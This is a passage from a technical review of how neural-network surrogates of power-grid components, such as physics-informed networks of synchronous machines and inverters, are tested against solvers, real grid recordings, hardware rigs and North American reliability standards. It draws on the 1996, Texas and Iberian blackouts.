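Ellinas and colleagues compared PINNs of synchronous machines, at three levels of detail, with a conventional solver. This is a verification because the solver uses the same machine equations. The second-order model has only the rotor's angle and speed as states, and the fourth- and sixth-order models add two and four states for the electrical behaviour of the windings.

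In one check, Ellinas and colleagues searched for the conditions that produce the largest error, whereas an ordinary test reports the average error over randomly drawn conditions. Because the calculation is differentiable, a program can compute how small changes in the conditions would affect the error, then move towards conditions that increase it. The search was limited to 100 trajectory evaluations for each machine model.

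The largest errors were near the edges of the operating region. The dynamics vary more there, and some variables change much faster than others, which makes it hard to train the network to fit them all equally well. Some devices also behave differently at the edges. Bossart and colleagues give the example of an inverter with no spare capacity, which responds to a rise in load very differently from one that can still increase its output. A network trained mostly on moderate conditions may average the two responses.

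The network really makes the error that the search finds, so its true worst error is at least that large. It could be larger, because the search may stop at a local peak and uses only 100 evaluations. According to CORDIS, the group's research project aims to provide "a provable upper bound of the prediction error" for its networks. The 2026 maxima are not such bounds.

A second check concerned the variety of the test trajectories. Random starting conditions often produce many similar swings, so a test set of a thousand runs may contain only a few kinds of behaviour. The average error over a hundred mild swings and one near loss of synchronism would mostly reflect the mild swings, even though the near loss matters most. Novelty-based sampling instead favours trajectories that differ from those already collected. Ellinas and colleagues found such trajectories more informative than nominal or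 randomly sampled cases.

The trajectories found in this way can also improve the network. In *Closing the Loop*, Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues (2022) proposed a workflow in which test results determine the next round of training data. One of its methods moves operating points step by step towards the stability boundary. Another uses a partly trained network to predict which inputs lie in the critical region, checks them with the physical model and adds them to the data. They tried the workflow on a model of a planned wind power hub in the North Sea. A trajectory that has been used for training can't serve as an independent test, so the search has to be repeated on the retrained network.

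### Bursts of residual and slow drift

Ellinas and colleagues tracked the residual and the solution error along the same trajectory for the sixth-order machine. The residual appeared in short bursts around rapid transients, while the solution error accumulated over time and became a visible drift even where the residual was modest.

For example, a residual of 0.1 per second that lasts 0.01 seconds changes the state by at most 0.001. A steady residual of 0.002 per second that lasts five seconds changes it by 0.01, ten times as much, even without any growth. But averaged over the five seconds, the squared residual of the burst is five times that of the steady error, so training would mainly reduce the burst rather than the more harmful steady error.

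A network can also have a small residual in the algebraic equations and still be inaccurate. In *Physics-Guided Dimension Reduction for Simulation-Free Operator Learning of Stiff Differential-Algebraic Systems*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2026) modelled a grid-forming inverter, which sets its own voltage and frequency instead of following the grid's. Its slow states change over 5 to 96 milliseconds, and its fast ones over less than a millisecond. A network trained with penalties left an algebraic residual of about 0.001, but its error in the slow states was 39.3 percent after the grid voltage fell to 0.6 per unit. Le and colleagues explain that the fast dynamics multiplied the residual by about 4,700.

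A version that solved the algebraic equations to 14 decimal places still had an error of 57 percent, because the network had to predict the inverter's rapid oscillations. Le and colleagues then let the network predict only the seven slow states, and used a conventional solver to calculate the fast states and the algebraic variables from those seven. The error fell to 1.42 percent.

This design also worked when Le and colleagues connected two separately trained inverter models to the same point on the grid without retraining them. A small solver adjusted the shared voltage until the currents balanced, which took two or three passes. After the grid voltage dropped to 0.8 per unit, the errors in the slow states over two seconds were 0.72 percent for one inverter and 1.16 percent for the other. Accurate components can therefore stay accurate when they interact, at least in this one reported event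 with two inverters near a fixed voltage. Larger systems would need a different solver for the shared voltages, and Le and colleagues have not tested any.

### The current that suffered most

In Ellinas and colleagues' test trajectories, the quadrature-axis current, $I_q$, had the largest mismatch of the interface variables. A machine's current has two components, along the direct axis $d$ and the quadrature axis $q$, which turn with the rotor. A simulator rotates the current by the rotor angle to convert between these axes and those of the network, so an error in the angle mixes the two components.

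If the angle is wrong by a small amount $\Delta\theta$ in radians, the error in $I_q$ is about $I_d\,\Delta\theta$, and the error in $I_d$ is about $I_q\,\Delta\theta$. With a direct-axis current of 1 per unit and no quadrature current, an angle error of one degree produces an error of 0.0175 in $I_q$ and almost none in $I_d$. That is nearly all of the interface error of 0.019 allowed in the worked example with $K_{yz} = 0.3$, even though a one-degree error may look very small on a plot of the rotor angle.

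Ellinas and colleagues conclude that tests should focus on the quantities the simulator receives. A large error in an internal state that barely affects the current may do less harm than a small error in one that affects it strongly.

### Conformal prediction

The acceptance bound requires a value for the interface error, but an engineer may have only examples of the network's past errors. Conformal prediction uses these examples to construct an interval with a stated coverage, which is the proportion of new cases whose true value should fall inside it. The method does not assume a particular shape for the error distribution.

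The standard version, split conformal prediction, sets aside $n$ calibration cases that played no part in training. For 95 percent coverage, the program sorts the sizes of the network's errors on these cases and takes the one at position $0.95(n+1)$, rounded up. With 99 cases, this is the 95th smallest. If that error is 0.03, the interval for a new prediction is the prediction plus or minus 0.03. The new case's error is equally likely to fall at any position in the ranking, so the true value falls inside the interval with a probability of at least 95 percent. This holds only if the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases.

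The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that the engineer might have drawn. With 19 cases, the rule selects the largest error. About one such set in seven contains no large errors, and then the interval covers less than 90 percent of new cases. Ellinas and colleagues found that the standard method tended to under-cover $I_q$ when the calibration set was small. They found that a more cautious rule, which uses an upper confidence bound on the proportion of misses, gave wider but more reliable intervals. In a simple version of that rule, an engineer with 59 cases would use the largest error instead of the 57th smallest, and could be 95 percent confident that the interval covers at least 95 percent of new cases.

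A small calibration set does not always cause a large shortfall in coverage. *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) reports calibrating with 9 to 100 trajectories on four physical systems outside power engineering, for a target coverage of 90 percent. Coverage stayed between 87 and 96 percent, and the number of trajectories mainly changed the width of the intervals. That method treats each whole trajectory as one calibration case. Successive points on one trajectory have similar errors, so 1,000 points from five trajectories contain much less information than 1,000 independent cases, which may explain some of the difference.

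The intervals for $I_q$ were about 0.09 to 0.10 per unit wide on average. If symmetric, they allow errors of nearly 0.05, about two and a half times the 0.019 in the worked example. Coverage of 95 percent therefore gives the engineer a fair estimate of the surrogate's error, but the estimated error may be too large for the intended simulation.

The bound also requires the error to stay below $\varepsilon$ at every instant. If an interval covers 95 percent of individual time points, a run of 200 steps will on average have ten steps outside it. Le and colleagues avoid this by using the largest error in each trajectory as one calibration case. With their target coverage of 90 percent, the interval should hold from start to finish in about nine trajectories out of ten.

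Le and colleagues calibrated their intervals on 100 trajectories with grid voltages between 0.5 and 1.05 per unit. The intervals covered 90.2 percent of new cases from that range, against a target of 90 percent, but only 9.7 percent of cases with deeper voltage sags, between 0.2 and 0.5 per unit. The researchers present this drop as a way to detect inputs outside the calibrated range, but calculating coverage requires the true trajectories, so a simulator couldn't use it during a new run.

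Even inside the calibrated range, coverage is an average over mild and severe events. If one event in ten is severe, an interval that covers 99 percent of mild events and 59 percent of severe ones has an average coverage of 95 percent. Wang and colleagues report average coverage of 94 to 96 percent for their inverter surrogate, but its coverage of severe events could likewise be much lower.

Ellinas and colleagues intended the conformal method for validation by playback, in which an engineer feeds a recorded terminal voltage into a component model and compares the model's current with the recorded one. Their playback data came from a simulation, so in practice the test was verification rather than validation. Playback also supplies the correct voltage, so it measures the component model's error without feedback from the grid. An engineer would still need the acceptance bound, or a run of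 the full simulator, to find out how that error affects the rest of the grid.

### Approval for a restricted region

The 2026 study took its machine parameters and training method from an earlier framework by the same group, *Physics-informed machine learning for power system dynamics* (2025). That framework combines methods for simplifying machine models, techniques for verifying that a network is correct, and Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, whose learned functions an engineer can plot and inspect. It also demonstrates PINNSim on simplified synchronous machines. It mainly helps engineers trust individual components, because they can find out what a network has learned and whether it agrees with the machine's equations. The acceptance bound adds a criterion for how close that agreement must be on a particular grid.

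Ellinas and colleagues regard their networks as promising for restricted operating regions but "not yet as unrestricted drop-in replacements" for conventional models. Their bound implies that the definition of such a region must include a minimum grid strength and a maximum simulation time, as well as a range of voltages and rotor speeds. The same interface error can be acceptable for one second on a strong grid but unacceptable for two seconds on a weak one.

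A range check on the inputs could keep the network within the region by switching to the conventional model outside it, but this saves time only if the simulation usually stays inside. In Thümmler and Kuroda's star simulation, the network's own errors pushed the simulation away from the training data, and the check then sent between 96.8 and 99.7 percent of the cells back to the exact solver. Better networks hardly changed that proportion, and the run with the check was slightly slower than one without any network. An engineer can test a grid component for this problem by running the full simulator on a set of faults and counting how often the conventional model takes over.

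## What do hardware tests and measurements from real grids show?

Recordings from real grids show that the equations engineers simulate are sometimes wrong. A neural network trained on such equations can satisfy them perfectly and still mispredict how the grid behaves. Engineers found the same problem in conventional models, which don't use machine learning, after a blackout in 1996 and two disturbances in Texas in 2021 and 2022. Researchers now propose using recordings to correct a model's errors, but two of the most developed proposals of 2026 used simulated data in place of real recordings. Tests on physical hardware can find other kinds of errors, such as delays that the equations leave out.

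### A perfect solution of the wrong equation

The machine in the earlier example has unit inertia and a stiffness of 4, and its undamped swing of $0.1\cos(2t)$ leaves no residual. If the real machine has a damping coefficient of 0.4 that the engineer left out of the equation, its swing shrinks in proportion to $e^{-0.2t}$. After 5 seconds the real swing is about 37 percent of its original size, while the network's swing has not shrunk.

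This error is on the safe side, because the real machine settles sooner than predicted. The opposite error is dangerous, and it can occur when controls elsewhere on a grid feed energy into a swing, which acts like negative damping. The table gives the size of the swing, in radians, for three values of the damping coefficient.

| Time | No damping | Damping of 0.4 | Damping of −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
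| Start | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 5 s | 0.100 | 0.037 | 0.128 |
| 10 s | 0.100 | 0.014 | 0.165 |
| 20 s | 0.100 | 0.002 | 0.272 |

A network could learn any of these columns with zero residual. If an engineer trained it on the equation behind the third column and the real grid behaved like the fourth, it would predict a machine at rest when the real one was swinging almost three times as widely as at the start. A certified bound on the solution error would not help, because it only limits how far the network's output is from the solution of the same wrong equation.

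Adding measured angles to the training data exposes the conflict between the measurements and the equation but doesn't resolve it, because the network's prediction falls between the real swing and the one the equation describes. An engineer who suspects the damping value is wrong can estimate it from the data, as Kang and colleagues did, but only if the equation includes a damping term.

### Recorded oscillations that the models did not predict

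On 10 August 1996 the western North American grid broke into four islands and about 7.5 million customers lost power. Before the break-up, recorders captured power oscillating between regions at roughly a quarter of a cycle per second. The oscillation grew until the lines tripped. Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999), in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, compared the recordings with a simulation of the event. With the standard models planners used at the time, the simulated oscillation died out.

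The simulation matched the measurements only after changes to several parts of the model, including the controls of a long high-voltage direct-current line, the governors of thermal plants and the behaviour of motors among the loads. No single missing term explained the growing oscillation. The swing equation was sound, but the damping of a whole grid comes from many devices, and small errors in modelling several of them were enough to change its sign.

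The disturbances near Odessa, Texas, involved faster equipment. On 9 May 2021, a fault at a gas-fired plant caused solar plants across a wide area to cut their output by about 1,100 MW. On 4 June 2022, another fault in the region cut solar output by about 1,700 MW and conventional generation by more than 800 MW. The solar plants were undamaged, and the faults were of a kind that plants are supposed to ride through. The solar plants' protection and control software made them trip or reduce power, in some cases because the phase-locked loop lost track of the grid's voltage or because a brief overvoltage reached a protection threshold.

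The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which investigated both events, found that the models supplied for many of these plants didn't represent the behaviour that caused the losses. A phasor model with an ideal phase-locked loop cannot represent a loss of synchronism, so a surrogate trained on it would not predict trips from that cause.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed within about 90 seconds, after rising voltage disconnected one group of plants after another. A 49-member expert panel published its final report in March 2026. According to ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, the panel blames a combination of oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generator disconnections.

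Many Spanish solar and wind plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the active power they produced. Absorbing reactive power holds the voltage down. In *The Iberian Blackout* (2025), Albustami and Taha calculate how much absorption the grid lost when such plants reduced their output by about 500 MW in less than a minute. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs 0.203 megavolt-amperes of reactive power (MVAr) for each megawatt it produces, so the loss was about 100 MVAr. The voltage rose and a transformer near Granada tripped, which removed another 165 MVAr of absorption and 355 MW of generation. Larger groups of plants disconnected 19 seconds later.

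According to the trade site Digital Substation, the operators' calculations that morning had rated the grid "N-1 secure", meaning that it should stay within its limits after losing any one piece of equipment. Albustami and Taha explain that a grid can pass such checks and still be close to a cascade, because the checks examine steady voltages on the transmission network, while the relays that disconnect a plant often measure the voltage inside the plant or on the far side of its transformer. Just before the first large trip, the transmission voltage near Granada was 417.9 kilovolts (kV), within the 380 to 420 kV range that most of Europe uses. A model that stops at the transmission network would have shown no violation there.

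Such a model can include the relays but give them the wrong settings. Digital Substation reports at least ten trips that did not comply with the applicable requirements. Some were instantaneous, although a delay should have let a short voltage spike pass. A simulation that uses the prescribed settings instead of those installed in the plants will show these plants staying connected.

The panel also used simulations to test what would have prevented the collapse. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that larger reserves of reactive power could have stopped the cascade in these runs. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British research centre UKERC, quotes the panel's conclusion that the peninsula's loss of synchronism with the rest of Europe "would not have been avoided" even with significantly higher inertia. The grid was not unusually short of inertia. Slides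 from NREL, a US national laboratory, give the Spanish operator's reported level as 2.3 seconds, above a European floor of 2 seconds.

Red Eléctrica (2026), the Spanish grid operator, uses the simulations to argue that the blackout would not have happened if certain conventional power stations had absorbed more reactive power. It stresses that other members of the panel ran the simulations, but it has an interest in the conclusion because it was responsible for operating the grid.

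Any such reconstruction depends on the order in which plants disconnected, which the panel could not fully establish. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel as writing that it could not identify why some generators tripped before the blackout, because their owners had no fault recordings. It also quotes the panel as writing that some recordings lack accurate time stamps and that it had to estimate the power lost from plants it could not observe. The finding on inertia seems fairly robust to these gaps, since the plants that tripped took away reactive absorption whatever the exact order. A claim about how much extra absorption at particular power stations would have been enough is more sensitive to the gaps.

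The panel's recommendations on simulation models address the same gaps. It asks operators across continental Europe to share dynamic grid models as part of a common effort to damp oscillations (ENTSO-E, *Expert Panel Final Report*, press slides, 2026). It also recommends a standard procedure for saving a snapshot of the common grid model immediately after a major event, so that engineers in different countries can simulate the event from the same starting point.

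EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) takes a similar view of models, stating that day-ahead and real-time simulations are only as useful as their models are accurate. EPRI, an American research institute, prepared the review for the Spanish generating companies Iberdrola and Endesa and based it on the panel's earlier factual report. It also had recordings from phasor measurement units (PMUs) at 74 nodes, covering 11:00 until the collapse, and used them to estimate that the damping of the oscillations that morning was close to zero. Such measured values could be used to correct a model's damping before the next event.

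Albustami and Taha's screening method applies the lesson about relays by predicting, for each possible event, the voltage at every overvoltage relay during the short interval before slower controls can act. Where a relay's settings are unknown, the method uses bounds on the missing data, and it lists the plants whose data are too poor to show that they are safe. They tried it on four standard test systems and on a 2,000-bus grid where they reproduced the blackout's mechanism. In comparisons with detailed simulations, it flagged every event that led to a further trip, and no plant it classified as safe tripped within the relay's time window.

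### Event playback

Engineers use event playback to check whether a model matches the real grid. For a single plant, they feed the model the voltage and frequency that a PMU recorded at the plant's terminals, then compare the model's active and reactive power with what the plant delivered. For a whole grid, they start the simulation from the operating point before the event, apply the same fault or loss of generation, and check whether the simulation reproduces the recordings at many nodes.

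*Causal Discovery for Resiliency-Prioritized Transmission Expansion Planning in Power Systems* (2026) describes a strict procedure that accepts a grid model only after three comparisons with PMU records taken when the grid's breakers were in the same positions as in the model. The model must match the frequency and damping of the grid's natural oscillations, as estimated from small fluctuations during normal operation. It must also match the pattern in which regions swing against each other and the voltages and frequencies recorded during events.

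The swinging machine shows why damping must be checked separately from oscillation frequency. Without damping, the equation gives an oscillation of 2 radians per second. With a damping of 0.4, the true rate is 1.99, and this half-percent difference would fall within almost any tolerance. The damping ratio, which measures how quickly a swing dies out relative to how fast it oscillates, is zero without damping and 0.1 with it. At a ratio of 0.1, each peak is only about half as high as the one before, so a recording of one full swing would reveal the error of leaving damping out.

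Where the model and the records disagree, the procedure adjusts uncertain settings, such as the gains of phase-locked loops and the slopes of droop controllers, within the ranges that manufacturers give. Several combinations of settings may fit equally well. If the machine's inertia, damping and stiffness are all twice as large as the model assumes, a free swing looks the same, because it depends only on their ratios. But a lasting power imbalance of 0.05 moves the real machine by 0.00625 radians, half of the 0.0125 that the model predicts. A model can therefore pass a playback test on one kind of event and fail on another.

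The procedure also replaces each class of fault with a pulse of lost power and extra reactive demand, because its linear model can't represent a full short circuit. It fits the size and length of the pulse to historical recordings. This makes the model quick to use, but the fit can hide some of the model's own errors. If the model has too much damping, for example, a slightly larger pulse will partly offset the error.

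Timing errors can also spoil a playback. Half an hour before the Iberian blackout, the grid oscillated at 0.63 Hz. If a recording of that oscillation were a tenth of a second out of step with the simulation, the two curves would be 23 degrees apart in phase, and the apparent error would reach 39 percent of the oscillation's amplitude even with a perfect model. PMUs avoid this by stamping each measurement with satellite time. But a PMU that reports 50 times a second can't resolve anything faster than 25 Hz, which leaves out many of the interactions between inverter controls. To check those, engineers need recorders that store the waveform itself.

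### Learning the operator's error

If a playback shows an unexplained mismatch, one option is to keep the model and train a neural network to predict the model's error. Mukherjee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) develop this approach at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in *Learning-Based Augmentation and Adaptation for Grid Sim-to-Real Model Discrepancy*. They cite NERC's findings that operators' simulations do not always reproduce recorded oscillations, and argue that conventional tuning is difficult when the source of the mismatch is unknown or when a manufacturer keeps its control software secret.

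For each recorded disturbance, the operator's simulator runs the same event from the same starting point. Subtracting the simulated trajectory from the recorded one gives the model's error over time, and a network learns to predict how that error will develop. The corrected prediction is

$$\hat x_k = x_k^{\text{op}} + \hat r_k$$

where $x_k^{\text{op}}$ is the operator's simulated state at time step $k$ and $\hat r_k$ is the predicted error. Mukherjee and colleagues call $r_k$ a residual, but it is a difference between two trajectories and has no connection with the residual of a PINN. The network has less to learn than a complete surrogate, because the simulator already supplies most of the behaviour.

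The test used the IEEE 68-bus system, a standard test grid, with added inverters. Both the "operator" grid and the "actual" grid were simulations that used the same kinds of equations. The operator's version had a droop of 1 percent, a damping of 0.15 and an inertia of 1.2, while the "actual" version had 2.1 percent, 0.05 and 0.7, so it oscillated more and for longer. The disturbances were sudden load changes at random nodes. Three types of neural network learned from 1,000 ten-second trajectories, and the table gives their root-mean-square errors on test cases.

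| | Angle | Frequency | Voltage (per unit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's model alone | 8.4° | 0.065 Hz | 0.0137 |
| With a long short-term memory network | 1.2° | 0.013 Hz | 0.0015 |
| With a neural ordinary differential equation | 1.2° | 0.017 Hz | 0.0015 |
| With a Transformer | 1.0° | 0.012 Hz | 0.0014 |

The Transformer network removed 81 to 90 percent of the error, and the similar results for three quite different networks suggest that the improvement doesn't depend on the choice of network. But the gap between the two grids came from changes in a few parameters. An engineer who knew which parameters were uncertain could have estimated them directly and obtained a physical model that also applied to other events. The learned correction should be most valuable when the equations lack something, such as an unknown protection function. Testing this would require leaving a mechanism out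 of the operator's model.

Each network also needs the first second of the true error before it can predict the rest, half a second at a time. During a real disturbance, an operator could supply that second from PMU data and forecast what follows. In a study of a fault that has not happened, there is no measured error to start from, so the network would have to predict the error from the operating point and the type of fault, which is harder.

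Real data would be scarcer too. An operator that recorded one informative disturbance a week would need 19 years to collect 1,000 of them, and the grid would change many times in that period. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore adapted their trained network to a further change in the simulated grid with only 50 new trajectories, which would take about a year to collect at that rate. They froze most of the network and adjusted the remaining layers on the new trajectories mixed with old ones, so that it did not forget the earlier conditions. The usual way of adapting a Transformer failed because the network retained the old grid's oscillation frequencies, so they had to add a small trainable module and retrain the network's representation of time.

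Mukherjee and colleagues say that using the method in practice would require the simulation to match the real grid's power flows, breaker positions and control settings at the moment of the event. Otherwise, the network will learn the engineer's mistakes in setting up the case as though they were errors in the model. The Iberian investigation shows how difficult this matching can be, even with a year to assemble the data. Mukherjee and colleagues also recommend testing each adapted network on disturbances not used in training, and comparing it with the uncorrected model, before anyone uses it.

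### Estimating what no PMU measures

Few generators have a PMU, so even a good recording covers only part of the grid. Dynamic state estimation fills in the rest by combining the measurements with a model, and a wrong model can make the estimate inaccurate. In *Dynamic State Estimation from Sparse PMUs via Physics-Informed Graph Neural Operators*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare hard and soft uses of the swing equation for this task.

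The neural network receives a short window of measurements from a few generators, with some samples missing, and estimates the rotor angle and speed of every generator at the start of the window. A solver then computes the whole trajectory from these estimates using the swing equations. Since the generators influence one another through the lines, the angle of a measured machine depends on the starting state of the unmeasured ones. Training compares the trajectory only with the measurements, so it needs no record of the unmeasured machines. When several PMUs are available, training sometimes leaves one PMU's data out of the network's input but still compares the prediction with that data, so the network learns to estimate unmeasured machines.

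In the hard version, the output always obeys the model. Le and colleagues state the limitation directly: if the model is imperfect, a trajectory forced to satisfy it "cannot match the true dynamics". The soft version adds a learned correction to the equation for each rotor's speed:

$$\frac{d\hat\omega_i}{dt} = f_i(\hat x) + c_i(t)$$

Here $f_i$ is the acceleration the model predicts for generator $i$ and $c_i$ is the correction. Training penalises large corrections, and a heavier penalty brings the soft version closer to the hard one. For the machine whose equation omits damping, the correction would have to supply the missing damping force, which is $-0.4$ times the speed. It would start at a peak of about 0.08 and shrink to about 0.03 after five seconds.

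The same correction can fit the error from a faulty sensor as easily as a missing damping term, because both appear as a mismatch between the model and the measurements. At a generator without a PMU, the correction cannot be checked directly.

Le and colleagues tested four grids with 9 to 118 buses, randomly changing the parameters of the simulated generators so that the estimator's model was slightly wrong. Their method was more accurate than the other estimators that need neither a fresh optimisation for each window nor records of the true states, except on the smallest grid. There, carefully tuned Kalman smoothers, which conventionally correct a running model with each measurement, were better when the model errors were large. Networks trained on the simulated true states were also more accurate than Le and colleagues' method on the two smallest grids, but not on the 118-bus grid. That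 advantage would be difficult to obtain in practice because a real operator doesn't have the true states.

All measurements were simulated, and the main tests assumed that a PMU reports the rotor angle directly. A real PMU measures voltages and currents at a substation. Le and colleagues also tested a more detailed machine model observed only through its terminal voltage, and their results held, though the model's parameters were exact in that study. They left out time-stamp errors and communication delays. Playing back real recordings, with one PMU withheld as a check, would test the method against errors in the equations as well as in the parameters.

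### Inverters with secret software

The equations of an inverter's hardware are simple and well known, but manufacturers usually keep its control software secret. This suits a mixed model, in which physics covers the hardware and a network learns the software. The current $i$ through an inverter's output filter obeys

$$L\,\frac{di}{dt} = e - v - Ri$$

where $L$ and $R$ are the filter's inductance and resistance, $v$ is the voltage at the terminals and $e$ is the voltage that the switches produce. Waveform recorders can measure $v$ and $i$, so a program can calculate $e$. In a steady state with a terminal voltage of 1 per unit, an active current of 0.5 and a filter reactance of 0.1, for example, $e$ leads the terminal voltage by 2.9 degrees. A network can then learn how the software chooses $e$ from recent measurements, while the filter equation remains a hard constraint. Mukherjee and colleagues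 point to physics-informed learning of inverters as an active line of recent work.

Such a model can learn only behaviour that appears in the recordings. If the software disconnects the inverter at 1.10 per unit but the recorded voltages never rose above 1.05, a network that fits every recording may still predict that the plant stays connected at 1.15. The plants near Odessa and in Spain tripped because of such thresholds. A learned model of a secret controller therefore needs the protection settings as a separate input, obtained from the plant's owner or from tests on the device.

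### Laboratory machines, test rigs and a control room

A hardware test can deliberately apply a voltage of 1.15 per unit to an inverter. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a computer simulates the grid in real time and exchanges signals with a physical device. If the device is a controller, the two exchange only measurements and commands. If it is a whole inverter, an amplifier reproduces the simulated voltage at the inverter's terminals, and sensors return the measured current to the simulation.

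Hardware tests include delays, sensor noise and limited computing speed, which stability proofs usually ignore. For example, a frequency measurement averaged over 0.1 seconds lags the true frequency by about 0.05 seconds, which is more than the 0.03 seconds that a steep droop response of 1 percent can tolerate when the inertia constant is 1 second.

The rig can also cause instability itself. In the simplest arrangement, the simulator uses each measured current one step late. An error of $\varepsilon$ in the current changes the simulated voltage by $X_s\varepsilon$, where $X_s$ is the reactance of the simulated grid. This changes the next current by $X_s\varepsilon/X_h$, where $X_h$ is the reactance of the hardware. With $X_h = 0.8$ and a grid reactance of 0.5, each error is 0.63 times the previous one, so errors die out. On a weak grid with a reactance of 1, each error is 1.25 times the previous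 one, and the test diverges even if the real inverter would have been stable. Engineers can prevent this by filtering the signals, but the filter alters the behaviour they want to measure. This makes weak grids, where neural controllers most need testing, the hardest to reproduce in a laboratory.

Neural controllers have run on physical machines for more than two decades. Venayagamoorthy, Harley and Wunsch (2003), in *Implementation of Adaptive Critic-Based Neurocontrollers for Turbogenerators in a Multimachine Power System*, replaced the voltage regulators and turbine governors of laboratory generators with neural networks that ran on a signal-processing card. In measurements, the networks kept their performance when operating conditions and the system's layout changed, while the conventional controllers lost some of theirs. The researchers fixed the networks' weights before operation because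 training them continuously on a live system could have made it unstable. The experiment is evidence that a trained network can control spinning machines, but a laboratory system with a few generators has far fewer ways to oscillate than a national grid.

*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation and Control* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes prototype software installed in the control centre of the power company in Jiangsu, a Chinese province. Every five minutes, the software exchanged data with the company's energy management system, and its neural networks chose actions to keep voltages within limits and reduce line losses. Their evidence for its performance comes from numerical studies on actual snapshots of the grid.

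Real snapshots test the controller on actual loads and voltages, which is a clear advance on a synthetic test grid. But a power-flow calculation predicts the effect of an action from the same network model that the company already uses, so an error in that model would affect both the choice of action and its assessment. The stronger test is to record the voltages before and after each action that operators carry out, and compare the change with the prediction. At intervals of five minutes, operators also have time to reject a bad suggestion. They can't do this with a neural controller that regulates frequency, because it acts within a fraction of a second.

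## What evidence do grid operators and regulators ask for?

Neither North America's reliability standards nor the European Union's AI Act specifies a test that a neural controller must pass before it acts on a transmission grid. The North American standards require engineers to compare their simulation models with the real grid's behaviour, whether or not the models contain neural networks. The AI Act will add testing and documentation duties for some learned systems from December 2027, but the supplier chooses the tests and decides what counts as passing.

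### One recorded event every two years

NERC writes the mandatory reliability standards for the North American grid, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve them. In 2023 FERC ordered new standards for inverter-based resources, citing 12 NERC reports on how such plants had behaved during disturbances. FERC approved five of these standards in its *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026). MOD-033-3 covers validating models of the grid, and MOD-026-2 covers models of individual plants.

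MOD-033-3 applies to planning coordinators, the organisations that study whether a region's grid can cope with future conditions. At least once every 24 calendar months, each coordinator must compare the power flows in its model with those on the real grid. It must also simulate a past local event and compare the result with what happened. Transmission operators and reliability coordinators, who oversee the grid in real time, must supply the data. MOD-033-3 replaces MOD-033-2 and requires the models to include inverter-based resources.

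A planning coordinator that did only the minimum would play back one event every two years. At that rate, it would take a century to collect the 50 new disturbances that Mukherjee and colleagues needed to adapt their error-correcting network to a changed grid. FERC counts 62 planning coordinators, so together they would produce about 31 comparisons a year, each for a different part of the grid. Those may be enough to reveal a badly wrong model, but they are far too few to train a network or estimate how often one fails.

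The order also sets no limit on how far a simulation may differ from a recording. FERC describes reliability standards as "objective-based", which lets each organisation choose the approach that suits its own system. Two coordinators could therefore disagree about whether the same mismatch requires a correction to the model.

### Models of individual plants

MOD-026-2 merges two older standards, one for voltage controls and one for turbine and frequency controls. According to NAES, a power plant services company, the older standards lapsed at the end of March 2026 and the new one took effect in April. Owners of generating plants must give their transmission planner a phasor model of the plant, with its parameters and documentation, and renew it on a schedule attached to the standard. Owners of inverter plants and high-voltage direct-current lines must also supply an electromagnetic transient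 model.

The requirement for detailed models has an exception for plants that were operating before the standard took effect and whose manufacturer no longer supports such a model. Six grid operators, including ERCOT and PJM, objected. They argued that phasor models alone are inadequate for studying systems with many inverters, and that the exception would leave planners to obtain models of equipment they have no access to. NERC replied that without the exception, owners would have to stress their plants deliberately to learn how they behave, which could endanger the grid. It suggested that planners use generic models with parameters from similar plants. FERC kept the exception, but owners must document that the manufacturer's support has ended.

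A network trained on recordings can miss a plant's protection thresholds, and so can a generic model with settings from a different plant.

The standards cover an individual inverter plant only if it is rated at 20 megavolt-amperes or more and connects at 60 kV or more. Ten thousand home batteries of 5 kW each could together supply 50 MW, but none would need its own model. For inverters on distribution networks, FERC directed planners towards DER_A, a standard model that represents many small devices as one. If all ten thousand batteries ran the same neural controller, DER_A's fixed equations might not capture some feature of the learned response.

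NERC is still developing its advice on how to make these comparisons. Texas RE, the regional body that monitors compliance with the standards in Texas, lists a NERC draft white paper on validating equipment models, which was open for comment from 4 August to 3 September 2026. It also outlines draft guidance on commissioning inverter plants, which includes tests before a plant enters service, monitoring afterwards, and further model validation once operating data are available.

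### What verification means for a neural network

FERC also approved definitions of model validation and model verification. Validation has its usual meaning. Verification means reviewing the documentation of the equipment's design and settings to confirm that the model's structure and parameters represent them. Researchers use "verification" in a broader sense.

Validation, as NERC defines it, works for any model that produces a simulated curve, including a neural network, but verifying a network is harder. In a conventional model, an engineer can check the gain of a phase-locked loop against the manufacturer's documents. The network that replaced such a loop in the wind turbine study has more than 8,000 weights between its layers, none of which corresponds to a documented setting. The engineer can still verify the conventional model that generated the training conditions, then measure how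 closely the network follows it. NERC's definition of verification covers only the first of these steps.

### The operator's final say

In a November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations, NERC warned that narrow AI, which is built for one kind of task, does not work outside the domain it was trained on. It said human operators should have the final say. ERCOT likewise describes machine learning in the control room as a source of recommendations that help its operators decide.

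In *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, sent to the US Department of Energy in April 2024, NERC listed voltage, stability and load frequency control among the tasks that AI might improve. It also suggested that protection settings could adapt automatically. NERC called this a preliminary view and based it on public information, some of which AI had generated. The list gives no evidence that a neural controller can do any of these jobs safely.

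NERC also wrote that AI tools could let less experienced operators perform the tasks of senior ones. This would help with a shortage of skilled staff, but operators who have the final say need experience to recognise a bad recommendation. A working group at CIGRE, the international body of grid engineers, warns in the public summary of technical brochure 946, *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, that less human oversight can leave people with a poorer understanding of what AI-driven decisions do to the grid. An audit in New York also cited risk in utilities' "growing dependency" on AI, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

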